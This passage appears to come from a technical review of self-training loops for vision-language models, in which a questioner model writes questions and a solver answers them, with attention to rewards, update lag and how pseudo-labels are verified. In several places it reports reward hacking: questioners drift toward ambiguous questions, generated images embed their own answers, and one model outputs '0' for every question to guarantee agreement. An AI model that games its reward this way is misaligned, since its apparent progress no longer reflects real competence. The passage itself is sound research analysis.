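where G is the number of questions about the image, |C| is the number of them in a cluster of similar wording, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for repetition. Suppose that four of the eight questions about a kitchen table are versions of "How many mugs are there?" and that the answers to one of them have c = 0.7. With λ = 1, that question earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A question with the same c but no near-copies earns 0.6 − 0.125 = 0.475. Questions in the wrong format earn nothing.

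The solver's phase is only partly on-line. The solver generates new answers at every step, but the questions and pseudo-labels stay the same until the phase ends.

He et al. ran three rounds on 47,000 images, without the images' human-written questions, and tested three models on seven benchmarks. Several of their printed averages don't match the individual scores. The plain mean of the seven scores rose from 30.2 to 48.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 40.4 to 49.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For MiMo-VL-7B it fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3, although the printed averages show a gain of about two points.

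The 3-billion-parameter model probably learned less about images than its gain suggests. It started at 20.0% on MMMU, whose questions have four options, and at 32.8% on HallusionBench, whose questions have two, so it scored below the 25% and 50% or so that guessing would give. After one round, it scored 91.8% on HallusionBench. A model that scores below chance is often not answering in the expected form, and learning that form can raise its score by many points.

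He and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models with GRPO on human-written questions and answers for the same images. The mean scores were 47.1 for the smaller model and 50.7 for the larger, close to the loop's results. But the loop did much better on HallusionBench, and without that benchmark, training on the human data gave means about 2 points higher for the smaller model and 5 points higher for the larger. The estimated accuracy of the loop's pseudo-labels also fell, from 72% in the first round to 61% in the third.

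### The questions that each reward attracts

The term 1 − 2|c − ½| comes from R-Zero. It is 0 when all the answers agree and reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly half of them match the most common answer. Other loops use min(c, 1 − c), which is half as large but ranks questions the same way. Both formulas depend only on the share of the most common answer, not on how the rest are distributed.

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, used the whole distribution. If a share p(a) of the solver's answers is a, their entropy is

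H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more alternatives. The questioner's reward is

exp(−(H − 0.90)² / (2 × 0.35²))

which is highest when H is 0.90 and falls off smoothly on both sides. EvoLMM samples five answers per question, but the formula works for any number. With natural logarithms, ten answers give these rewards:

| How ten answers divide | c | R-Zero's reward | EvoLMM's reward |
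|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Eight and two | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Six, two and two | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Five and five | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Five the same, five all different | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| All different | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

R-Zero's reward is the same for two competing answers as for one answer surrounded by random guesses. The entropy band gives the second case a much smaller reward.

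Neither reward depends on why the answers differ. If a teapot half hides the fourth mug in a photograph, a solver asked how many mugs there are might answer "four" five times and "three" five times. This is a useful question, since it has a correct answer that the solver finds only some of the time. The solver might also split evenly between "yes" and "no" when asked "Are there many mugs on the table?" That question has no correct answer, but it earns the same reward as the first, which is the maximum under R-Zero's formula. Both questions also pass VisPlay's filter. The pseudo-label is then whichever answer the tie-break selects, and the solver learns to give that answer more often.

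Ambiguous questions are easy to write, so a questioner can learn to rely on them. *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that without further controls, its questioner increasingly asked the solver to estimate quantities or physical values that a single image does not determine. Answers to such questions vary naturally, so the questioner doesn't have to learn what is hard for the solver.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a study of text-only reasoning, rewards the questioner for disagreement among several solvers instead of one solver's uncertainty. This could help with mistakes that one solver makes consistently, because another solver may not share them. However, an ambiguous question would probably still divide the solvers.

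Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, took a different approach with Marvo, a loop for models that can write Python code to crop, enlarge or measure parts of an image. Marvo's questioner uses these tools to inspect the image, then writes a multiple-choice question and its own answer y. The solver answers with and without tools, and the reward is

p(y with tools) − p(y without tools)

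where each p is the probability that the solver chooses y. If zooming in on the table raises the solver's accuracy on the half-hidden mug from 50% to 90%, the question earns 0.4. Zooming in doesn't help anyone decide if four mugs are "many", so that question should earn about 0. Questions that the solver always answers correctly, or never does, also earn 0. In practice the reward is noisy, because Marvo makes only one attempt with tools and one without, so a single question earns 1, 0 or −1.

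EvoLMM also softens the solver's reward. VisPlay's solver earns 1 or 0, but EvoLMM's earns p^0.7, where p is the share of samples that agree with its answer, minus a small penalty for wordiness. An answer given by two samples out of five earns about 0.53 before the penalty. Thawakar and colleagues used an older method, REINFORCE, which compares each reward with a running average instead of with the other rewards in a group. They trained only small add-on sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, for each role. Training with about 6,000 images raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 84.0% to 86.7% on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, and from 68.5% to 70.5% on MathVista. The same loop with an all-or-nothing majority reward reached only 84.6% and 68.9%. Training all the weights with the soft reward brought almost no gain, and the questioner sometimes became repetitive.

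Thawakar and colleagues also ran their loop on a model with 72 billion parameters, far more than most published loops use. Its score rose from 88.2% to 91.0% on ChartQA and from 73.9% to 76.4% on MathVista. These gains were slightly larger than the smaller model's.

### Update lag

A questioner learns to challenge the solver as it was when the questioner's phase began. If each phase lasts B steps, round t goes as follows:

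- The questioner trains for B steps on rewards from the solver sₜ, which does not change.
- The updated questioner and sₜ produce the dataset Dₜ.
- The solver trains for B steps on Dₜ and becomes sₜ₊₁.

By the end of its phase, the solver may have learned to count half-hidden mugs, but it is still training on questions selected for a model that could not. The questioner gets no feedback from the improved solver until the next round, a delay called update lag.

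Xu and colleagues' loop, RISE, trains each role in four phases of 5 steps, where earlier loops used one phase of 20. The number of updates stays the same, but each role adapts to the other role four times as often.

RISE also changes the questioner's reward. For a correctly formatted question, it is

min(c, 1 − c) + 0.2v + 0.2b

The value of v is 1 if the question passes a validity check and 0 if it fails. The current solver does this check itself, with a separate prompt that asks if the question is well formed, can be answered from the image alone, and fits the skill that the questioner has declared for it. There are six skills, including fine-grained perception, logical reasoning, and mathematics and counting. The bonus b encourages rare ones:

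b = max((n̄ − n_k)/n̄, 0)

Here n_k is the number of recent questions for skill k, and n̄ is the average over all six skills. If the average is 100 and logical reasoning has 40, a logical question has b = 0.6 and gets an extra 0.12. Questions for skills that are already common get no bonus and no penalty.

The validity term is fairly weak. An invalid question whose answers split evenly still earns 0.5, more than the 0.4 for a valid question with an eight-to-two split and no skill bonus. The solver's main protection is a filter that removes all invalid questions before its training phase. The filter also removes questions whose pseudo-label the solver judges wrong, and keeps about the same number of questions for each skill.

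Xu and colleagues ran 60 steps per role and averaged seven benchmarks, weighted by their number of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 48.17 to 52.26 and Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.38 to 57.37. Three quarters of the smaller model's gain came in the first 20 steps. They also tested versions of the loop with some parts removed, again with Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Version | After 20 steps | After 40 steps | After 60 steps |
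|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of 20 steps, no validity check | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Phases of 5 steps, no validity check | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Phases of 20 steps, validity check | 49.81 | 50.80 | 50.80 |
| Phases of 5 steps, validity check | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Full RISE, with the skill bonus | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

Short phases sped up learning at first, but without the check they left the model more than three points below where it started. A questioner that gets fresh feedback more often also learns to exploit the reward sooner. In the late stages without the check, fewer than 10% of generated examples were both valid and correctly labelled.

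Qwen3-VL-8B was less fragile. Without the check, it still reached 56.19, and about 30% of its late examples were sound. Removing both the skill bonus and the balancing gave 56.36, and returning to long phases gave 55.65, so phase length mattered most for this model.

Phases can also be too short. When the roles switched after every step, Qwen2.5-VL-7B led at 20 steps, with 50.94, but fell to 50.71 by the end. Xu and colleagues think the questioner was targeting short-lived weaknesses in the solver, and the solver had too little time to learn from one set of questions before the next. They chose the phase length by hand, and the best value may differ for other models.

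The solver can check questions even though they are designed to confuse it. Xu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a stronger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, during the Qwen3-VL-8B run. The solver caught about 90% of the bad examples, and about 70% of the examples it rejected were bad. Neither figure clearly declined during training. Losing some good questions does little harm, because the loop can easily generate more.

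### Where Marvo stops learning

Yang and colleagues analyse Marvo as a game between the questioner and the solver, and look for its Nash equilibria, the states in which neither player can raise its own reward by changing alone. They assume that as long as the solver gets some questions wrong, some small change to its weights would help. The questioner's best strategy is to write only questions with the largest margin available. At an equilibrium, the solver answers all of these correctly with tools, which leaves two possibilities:

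- In a gap-closed equilibrium, the solver also answers them all correctly without tools. It has learned to read the tiny sign in the background without enlarging it, for example, and the margin is zero on every question.
- In a gap-saturated equilibrium, the solver still needs the tools. The questioner earns the largest margin it can find, and the solver has nothing left to gain.

If the solver answers each question either always correctly or never correctly, every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, so all advantages are zero and the solver stops changing. The loop cannot be at equilibrium while the solver answers some questions correctly only part of the time, because more training would improve its score on them.

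In this analysis, "correctly" means in agreement with the questioner's answer, which may be wrong. The two roles could reach either equilibrium while agreeing on false answers, so the mathematics describes when learning stops but not how good the solver will be.

Yang and colleagues first gave the models supervised training in using the code tools. In each round, they then trained the questioner for 10 steps and the solver for 20, using a new set of 1,280 images. Early on, the questioner improved mostly in formatting. The share of its outputs without a usable question and answer fell from 30% to 17% over the run, and the margin began to rise only after the first round.

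Yang and colleagues compared Marvo with R-Zero's reward in the same setting. The overall scores cover seven benchmarks of tool use, visual search, mathematics and everyday scenes:

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R-Zero | 36.6 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Marvo | 36.6 | 40.1 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, R-Zero | 47.9 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
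| Qwen3-VL-4B, Marvo | 47.9 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

Marvo finished ahead of R-Zero with both models, but either reward produced most of the improvement. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.1 points overall with Marvo and 5.6 with R-Zero. Much of the gain came from one mathematics benchmark, WeMath, where the model started at 31.9% and reached 58.6% with Marvo and 56.5% with R-Zero. The overall scores are not plain means of the seven benchmarks. The plain means rise from 44.7 to 52.7 with Marvo and 50.7 with R-Zero, which makes the gap between the two slightly larger.

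The margin reward should help most where tools matter, and the results partly support this. On TIR-Bench, which requires manipulating images, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 22.3% to 23.8% with Marvo and fell to 22.1% with R-Zero. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, it reached 83.8% with Marvo and 79.1% with R-Zero, a difference of only about nine of the 191 questions. Marvo was also steadier, with benchmark scores falling in 5 of 42 round-to-round changes, compared with 9 for R-Zero. The solver received a separate bonus of 0.2 for using tools, so the questions alone do not explain its growing use of them.

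Marvo's gains also depended on the starting model, and were small for one that had already had extensive reinforcement learning with human-labelled questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that the earlier training had made its answers too uniform, leaving few alternatives for the loop to reinforce. The questioner's own benchmark scores barely changed, although it practised with the same tools. On TIR-Bench it scored 19.8%, 19.5% and 19.8% in the three rounds.

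Yang and colleagues then extended Marvo to eight rounds, longer than most published loops:

| Round | WeMath | MathVision-Mini | V* | TIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.2 | 27.3 | 77.5 | 21.7 |
| 6 | 62.1 | 24.0 | 78.5 | 20.7 |
| 7 | 64.2 | 23.4 | 72.3 | 21.1 |
| 8 | 64.3 | 23.7 | 74.4 | 21.0 |

Three of the four scores peaked in round 5 or 6 and then fell, while the fourth, WeMath, ended slightly higher. The equilibria do not explain the declines, since a loop at equilibrium would stop changing.

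Errors in the training data are a better explanation. Yang and colleagues used a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, to check the questions and answers from each round. It rated 68.5% of them accurate in round 1, between 62% and 67% in the next three rounds, 58.7% in round 5 and 43.6% in round 8. If those ratings are right, more than half of the solver's training questions had a wrong answer or some other fault by round 8, though the checking model may have made more mistakes as the questions became harder.

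Marvo's filter could not stop the decline. It removes questions where the solver matches the given answer on all four attempts or on none, so a false answer survives if the solver agrees with it on some but not all attempts. The solver agrees with more false answers as it trains on them. Yang and colleagues expect R-Zero's majority vote to fail in the same way, because both roles drift from the truth together.

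### Harder questions and better solvers

In an on-line loop, a falling score on new questions can mean that the solver is getting worse, that the questions are getting harder, or that their answers are getting less reliable. To tell these causes apart, developers can save the solver and the questions from every round and test each solver on each set. *EvoVid* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a loop that learns from unlabelled videos.

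EvoVid uses the questioner reward min(c, 1 − c) with a penalty for repetition, and adds a reward for questions that depend on the order of events. The solver answers each question several times with the frames in order and several times with them shuffled. The extra reward is the drop in self-consistency from shuffling, or zero if there is no drop. "What colour is the mug?" should earn nothing extra, while "Did she fill the mug before she opened the fridge?" probably would. The questioner is given only part of each video, and the solver earns a further reward for identifying which part the question came from.

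For the comparison, Huang and colleagues took a sample of questions from each round and used GPT-5.4's answers as the reference. The table gives the percentage that each solver answered correctly:

| Solver | Questions from round 1 | Questions from round 2 | Questions from round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0 | 19.0 | 13.5 |
| After round 1 | 35.5 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| After round 2 | 36.5 | 23.5 | 18.5 |
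| After round 3 | 38.0 | 24.5 | 22.0 |

Scores rise down each column, so the solver improved on every fixed set of questions, but they fall from left to right across each row. A developer who tested only the newest questions before each training phase would have seen scores of 33.0%, 20.5% and 18.5%, and might have concluded that the solver was getting worse.

Huang and colleagues take the falling scores as evidence that the questions became harder. The questions may also have become more ambiguous, which can't be ruled out from the table because ambiguity would also make the solver match GPT-5.4's answers less often. This is a real concern because even the final solver agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 22% of the latest questions.

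Huang and colleagues compared the full loop with a version that trains only the solver and leaves the questioner untrained, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The full loop's mean score over six video benchmarks was 1.6 to 3.3 points higher. For the three larger models, training on the untrained questioner's questions brought almost no gain, so adapting the questions to the solver seems to have been necessary.

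The same test gives a more mixed result for VisPlay. After three rounds, all three of its models scored higher than versions trained with an untrained questioner. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B didn't benefit from the full loop until the third round. Its mean was 44.0 after the first round and 41.0 after the second, compared with 46.1 with the untrained questioner.

EvoVid raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 47.9 to 50.0, a smaller gain than supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO on human-curated data, which reached 51.3. A basic loop without the two video rewards reached 48.6. When Huang and colleagues continued past three rounds, the three larger models generally kept improving, but the smallest peaked at round 3 and then declined slightly.

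### Starting without any images

All these loops need a supply of images or videos. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by adding a third role, a coder. The questioner describes a picture, the coder writes a program that draws it, and the solver receives the resulting image. All three start as copies of the same vision-language model. Each is trained in turn with GRPO while the other two stay frozen.

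The questioner writes a description, an easy question with an answer, and a hard question without one. For example, it might describe a bar chart of mug sales in four cities. The easy question could be which city has the tallest bar, and the hard one could be by what percentage that city's sales exceed the average. If the solver cannot answer the easy question, the drawing probably does not match the description. The solver trains on the hard question, with its most common answer as the pseudo-label.

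For each image that the coder draws successfully, the main part of the questioner's reward is

min(R, 0.5) + min(c, 1 − c)

where R is the share of the solver's answers to the easy question that match the questioner's answer, and c is its self-consistency on the hard one. A failed drawing earns 0. Further terms penalise repetition, hard questions that turn out to be easy, and batches in which one type of picture makes up more than half. The coder earns rewards for code that runs, for images that allow the solver to answer the easy question, and for suitably difficult hard questions.

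Li and colleagues tested the solver on ten benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 50.7 to 53.0 in the first round, 54.1 in the third and 54.5 in the fifth. (The paper's text gives 56.6 for the fifth, but the ten scores average 54.5.) About 60% of the total gain came in the first round. The benchmarks include photographs as well as charts and diagrams, so some of what the model learned from drawings carried over. The seed model must already be able to write drawing code. Early in training, about 70% of the drawings by the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models worked, compared with about 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model, which also gained less.

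Without a penalty for common picture types, the reward can quickly redirect data collection. With the penalty removed, the average score rose from 50.3 to 51.7 in the first round, but then fell to 51.3 and 49.4, below the starting point. Li and colleagues inspected samples and found that the loop had drifted towards histograms and a few other pictures that are easy to draw. Even the ChartQA score fell, from 76.6% to 68.8%, although the model was training on many charts.

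Removing the 0.5 limit on R caused a different problem. The easy question could then contribute up to 1 to the reward and the hard question only 0.5, so making images whose questions were trivial to answer raised the reward. The generated images increasingly contained the answers as text. The solver still improved, from 50.3 to 52.3, but by less than with the limit in place.

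## Deciding which generated examples are correct

A loop trains on whatever its verifier accepts, so the next model can learn errors the verifier misses. Verifiers differ in which errors they miss and in whether they change along with the model.

| Verifier | Errors that pass | Does it change with the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Mistakes in the dataset, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer | No |
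| Majority vote | Any wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one | Yes |
| The model judging itself | Errors that look right to the model, such as objects it expects to see | Yes |
| Frozen earlier model | The original model's blind spots, and errors too subtle for it to notice | No |
| Peer models | Errors that the models share | Yes, if the peers also train |
| Program execution | Faults in the program, or in the facts that it receives | Execution does not, but the model may write the program or supply the facts |

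Loops that write their own questions have no known answers to check against, so most verify answers by majority vote instead.

### How a vote can entrench an error

Suppose a photograph shows four mugs, one half hidden by a teapot. When asked how many mugs there are, the model answers "four" with probability 0.40 and "three" with probability 0.45. Various rare answers make up the remaining 0.15.

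The model's most common answer, "three", is wrong, so more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. If a coin toss settles ties, "three" wins the vote about 57% of the time with 10 samples, 71% with 100 and 96% with 1,000.

Training then widens the gap. If the vote selects "three" and one round of training doubles the odds of that answer, reducing the probabilities of all the others proportionally, the probability of "three" rises to 0.62 and that of "four" falls to 0.28. A vote of 10 samples now selects "three" about 89% of the time. After a second round with the same effect, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.17. VisPlay's filter, which has an upper limit of 0.75 on self-consistency, would typically accept this question in both rounds and reject it only after the model had learned the wrong count.

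*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching its most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

For a single question, voting helps if the right answer is the model's most common one, even if its probability is below one half. If the right answer is "four", with probability 0.40, and six wrong answers have 0.10 each, "four" would win easily given enough samples.

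Training on a model's own majority votes raises average accuracy across a dataset only if the gains on some questions outweigh the losses on others. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) describe a model that is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 55%. If each question has only one competing wrong answer, this training eventually takes accuracy to 100% on the first half and zero on the second, so the average falls to 50%. For a loop to work, the voted answers must be more accurate than the individual ones in every round, according to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025).

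He and colleagues estimate that the accuracy of VisPlay's pseudo-labels fell from 72% to 61% over successive rounds, with 65% correct in the second. They used a separate model, ChatGLM-Flash, to check the labels for questions about the same 200 images in each round. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels for text problems declined similarly, from 79% to 63%.

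He and colleagues attribute the decline to harder questions. This probably explains only part of it, because each solver they tested scored three or four points lower on the third set of questions than on the first, while label accuracy fell 11 points. Voting accuracy can fall faster than the accuracy of individual answers, since a small drop in the correct answer's probability may be enough to put a wrong answer ahead. Even so, the labels stayed more accurate than the solvers, none of which exceeded 45% on the third set. That may be why the solver continued to improve.

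### Why many wrong votes do little harm

The mug example treats one question alone, but a model learns from many questions at once, all using the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes therefore matter less than they seem to. They compared the weight updates that known answers and majority votes would produce from the same responses, using five text-only models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in a question's output came from its own label, and the rest came from the other questions.

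The update from voting can be written as

G_vote = (1 − β) G_known + E

Here G_known is the update that known answers would give, β is the share of it that is lost with voting, and E is the part of the voting update that points in another direction. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, E grows in proportion to √B, where B is the number of questions in the batch. The correct signal points in a direction that many questions share, so it grows in proportion to B and outweighs E in large batches. If the errors also share a direction, E grows in proportion to B too, and a larger batch doesn't help.

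Wilson and colleagues tested how labeling errors affect training by corrupting known labels. They measured the cosine between the expected update and the correct one, which is 1 when both point the same way. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule, which marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the correct direction.

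Majority votes behaved like the random flips. After 20 training steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of 66 hard mathematics problems where it was initially wrong, although the model had not trained on those problems. Training with known answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on 500 test problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voted labels. These training runs used only one model. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

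The result may not fully apply to images. An image encoder that regularly misses half-hidden objects would cause undercounts in thousands of photographs, and these errors would reinforce each other.

Voting can also create a shared error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a text model that, after 846 steps of training on its own votes, gave the final answer "0" to unrelated science questions. Its written reasoning still reached the correct results, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose, but always answering "0" guaranteed agreement, which earned the full reward.

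### Judging better than generating

A model may recognise a correct answer more reliably than it produces one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting advantage the generation–verification gap:

gap = J(answers weighted by the verifier) − J(all answers)

J is the average accuracy over a set of questions. The verifier reweights or filters the answers to each question separately, so it cannot create a gap just by discarding hard questions.

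Suppose half of a model's answers to the mug question are correct. The model judges its own answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Correct answers then make up 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% of those it keeps, compared with 50% before filtering, so the gap is 10 points. If it accepted 90% of both, the gap would be zero.

The gap in accuracy between the filtered answers and the model's unfiltered answers limits how much a round can add. If the trained model matches the accuracy of the filtered answers to within ε, its gain is within ε of the gap. Scores sometimes rise by more than the gap, but in the experiments by Song and colleagues this happened because the model had learned the expected answer format.

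These measurements of the gap come from text models that are now old. On trivia questions the gap was below one point at every model size tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Similarly, a model that can't name a rare bird in a photograph may not be able to check a proposed name. Small Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the gap for the smaller Qwen-2 models was about zero.

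Song and colleagues ran a loop on arithmetic word problems with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds. Individual answers became more accurate, but the chance of finding at least one correct answer among many samples fell. The models had probably rejected rare correct answers and then stopped producing them.

Evidence on whether vision-language models can check their own outputs is mixed. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) reports that choosing among answers by the model's own verification improved accuracy less than majority voting did. Self-checking looks more promising for captions. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned a clock that was not in the picture, but answered "No" when asked directly if there was one. The paper's 500-image test removed only objects that were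 absent, so it doesn't measure how often the model would reject real ones. Checking for one object is also much easier than judging a page of reasoning.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the same model's judgements to train a small, fixed scoring model in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*. When this scorer guided caption writing, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, although the captions also covered slightly fewer of the real objects. This shows that the judgements contain useful information, but the captioning model's weights didn't change, so the experiment doesn't show that repeated rounds of training could keep benefiting from those judgements.

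### Using another model as the verifier

A frozen copy of the original model tends to become a less effective verifier as the loop improves the generator. Song and colleagues found that the gap between verification and generation ability grows with a stronger verifier and shrinks with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

Using a frozen model to write the labels can also weaken training. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the untrained base model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model, yet delivered much less of the correct update. This doesn't rule out using a frozen model as a filter, as the Self-Evolving Visual Questioner does. A compromise is to update the verifier slowly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method and another that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear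 from the votes, but cautions that such rewards still depend on the model's own answers.

A larger judge is usually better. In *When to Rethink* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered again whenever a separate judge rejected their answer, and final accuracy was generally higher with larger judges. But a model that relies on a much stronger judge in its training loop is partly learning from that judge.

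Peers of similar strength can also supply the labels. In Co-RL, two models answer the same question several times, and each trains on the other's most common answer. Let p_A and p_B be their probabilities of answering correctly. Assuming that there is one competing wrong answer and that both learn at the same rate, Yang, Bian and colleagues prove that both models end up correct if

p_A + p_B > 1

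and both end up wrong if the sum is below 1. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the stronger model rescues the weaker one, which would have learned the wrong answer by itself. With 0.6 and 0.3, the weaker model drags down a peer that would have succeeded alone. Pairing therefore helps most when the models have different weaknesses.

Yang, Bian and colleagues paired vision-language models from different families and tested them on four benchmarks of visual mathematics. These are the averages after training on one of their two datasets:

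| Model | Before training | Own votes | Peer's votes | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.71 | 42.42 | 43.38 | 42.75 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 43.49 | 47.48 | 47.87 | 48.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.93 | 47.95 | 54.42 | 52.49 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71.43 | 73.20 | 73.05 | 72.96 |

The choice between training on a model's own votes and a peer's made the clearest difference for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got worse when it trained on its own. For the other models, the results differed by less than a point. Training on a peer's votes also gave better results than training on known answers in three of the four cases, so something other than label accuracy must affect the result.

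Models from different families make better pairs because they share fewer errors. Among the text models in the study, exactly one model in a pair was right on 29–31% of problems when the two came from different families, compared with 19–25% when they came from the same family.

### EVE: answers from programs that edit images

Running a program can settle an answer without any model's opinion. Heng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EVE*, built a loop around this idea, with a questioner and a solver that start as copies of the same model. Each task has four steps:

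1. The questioner sees an image and two example programs. It writes a Python function that edits the image, along with four different settings for it.
2. A restricted environment runs the function with each setting and produces four edited images.
3. Templates turn these into multiple-choice questions. One type gives a setting and asks which image it produces, and the other gives an edited image and asks which setting produced it.
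4. The solver sees the images and the code, and earns a reward for the answer that the execution has fixed.

A program might crop a photograph of a kitchen table and rotate the result. The correct option is certain even if no model can count the mugs on the table. Two edits could still look the same, so the loop rejects programs whose outputs are nearly identical. It also forbids comments in the code because they might give away the answer or mislead the solver.

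The questioner's reward is

0.2 × format + 0.4 × validity + 0.4 × difficulty + 0.3 × diversity

The format and validity scores are each 0 or 1. The difficulty score uses R-Zero's formula but replaces self-consistency with the share of the solver's six attempts that are correct. The diversity score ranges from −1 to 0 and is lowest for programs that closely resemble many others in the batch.

The pool of example programs starts with a jigsaw, a rotation, a crop and a drawn box, and then grows to include up to 50 of the questioner's programs with the best difficulty scores. During training, the questioner began to combine these edits and add new ones, such as mirroring and colour changes.

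Heng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with EVE and with VisPlay, using the same images and training settings. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks:

| Round | VisPlay | EVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.48 | 66.48 |
| 1 | 67.63 | 67.46 |
| 2 | 67.45 | 68.21 |
| 3 | 67.69 | 68.43 |
| 4 | – | 68.69 |
| 5 | – | 68.68 |

In a comparison of label accuracy over the rounds, EVE's labels, which come from execution, stayed correct, while VisPlay's got worse. VisPlay's benchmark average hardly changed after the first round, even as its labels declined. EVE kept improving until the fourth round, though not on every test. Its MathVista score fell from 79.3 to 77.8 in the third round.

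Correct labels were not enough by themselves. Heng and colleagues removed parts of the questioner's reward and averaged four of the benchmarks, on which the model had started at 68.79:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVE | 70.20 | 70.30 | 70.48 |
| No diversity reward | 68.97 | 69.53 | 69.40 |
| No diversity or difficulty reward | 68.95 | 68.89 | 68.57 |

Removing the diversity reward lowered the final score from 70.48 to 69.40. When the difficulty reward was also removed, the model finished slightly below its starting score, even though every version took its answers from execution.

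### VQS: answers from a written record of the image

EVE's questions are about edits. When questions are instead about what the picture shows, a model can invent both a question and its answer. For example, the questioner might ask about the colour of a teapot in a photograph that has no teapot. If the solver answers "white" three times out of five because many teapots are white, the example passes a consistency check and the loop rewards that answer.

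Heakl and colleagues developed VQS to reduce such errors. A copy of the model, called the parser, first turns the image into a structured record. The record is a list of objects, their attributes and relations for a photograph, a table for a chart, and a set of labelled parts and arrows for a diagram. Programs from 70 handwritten families then generate questions from the record and compute the answers. For example, if the question is how many mugs there are, the program counts the mugs in the record.

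A question must pass three checks before the solver trains on it:

- The parser's model looks at the image again and confirms each fact that the program used, with a separate yes-or-no answer for each.
- The same model tries the question four times without the image. If more than half of its answers are correct, the loop drops the question.
- The solver answers eight times and must be right at least once but not every time.

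Human raters compared this method with two alternatives on 500 questions. The last two columns follow from the reported percentages:

| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Correct among those kept | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with checks | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |
| Model as judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |

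VQS kept about as many right answers as voting did, with only a fifth as many wrong ones.

The programs guarantee the calculation but not the facts that go into it. The same model serves as parser and checker, so the checker could miss the parser's mistakes. To test for this, Heakl and colleagues altered a number or label in 247 claims, and the checker rejected 244 of them. The parser's natural mistakes may be harder to catch than these deliberate errors. Four other models reviewed claims that the checker had accepted. At least two of the four rejected 26.7% of the claims about diagram arrows and 8.3% of those about chart values, but none about whether an object was present.

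The loop also uses the checks to train the parser. The parser writes four records for each image, and the loop keeps the one with the largest share of confirmed facts if it is clearly better than the average. Checking each fact separately resulted in 96.1% correct answers, compared with 94.0% when asking for one verdict on the whole record.

VQS raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 3.18 points for Qwen3-VL-2B, 2.32 for the 4B model and 2.43 for the 8B model. The best of five competing loops gained 1.01, 1.04 and 0.66 points, respectively. Heakl and colleagues ran three rounds on the same images with the 2B model, and its total gain grew from 3.18 points after the first round to 3.41 after the second and 3.84 after the third.

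The loop needed a good parser. With an untrained one, 13.2% of answers were wrong, and the 2-billion-parameter solver's score fell from 59.2 to 58.0. The drop is surprising because VisPlay slightly improved the same model even though about a quarter of voted labels are wrong. Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests a possible reason: a parser that misreads charts in a consistent way passes the same mistake to every question built from them, so the errors accumulate.

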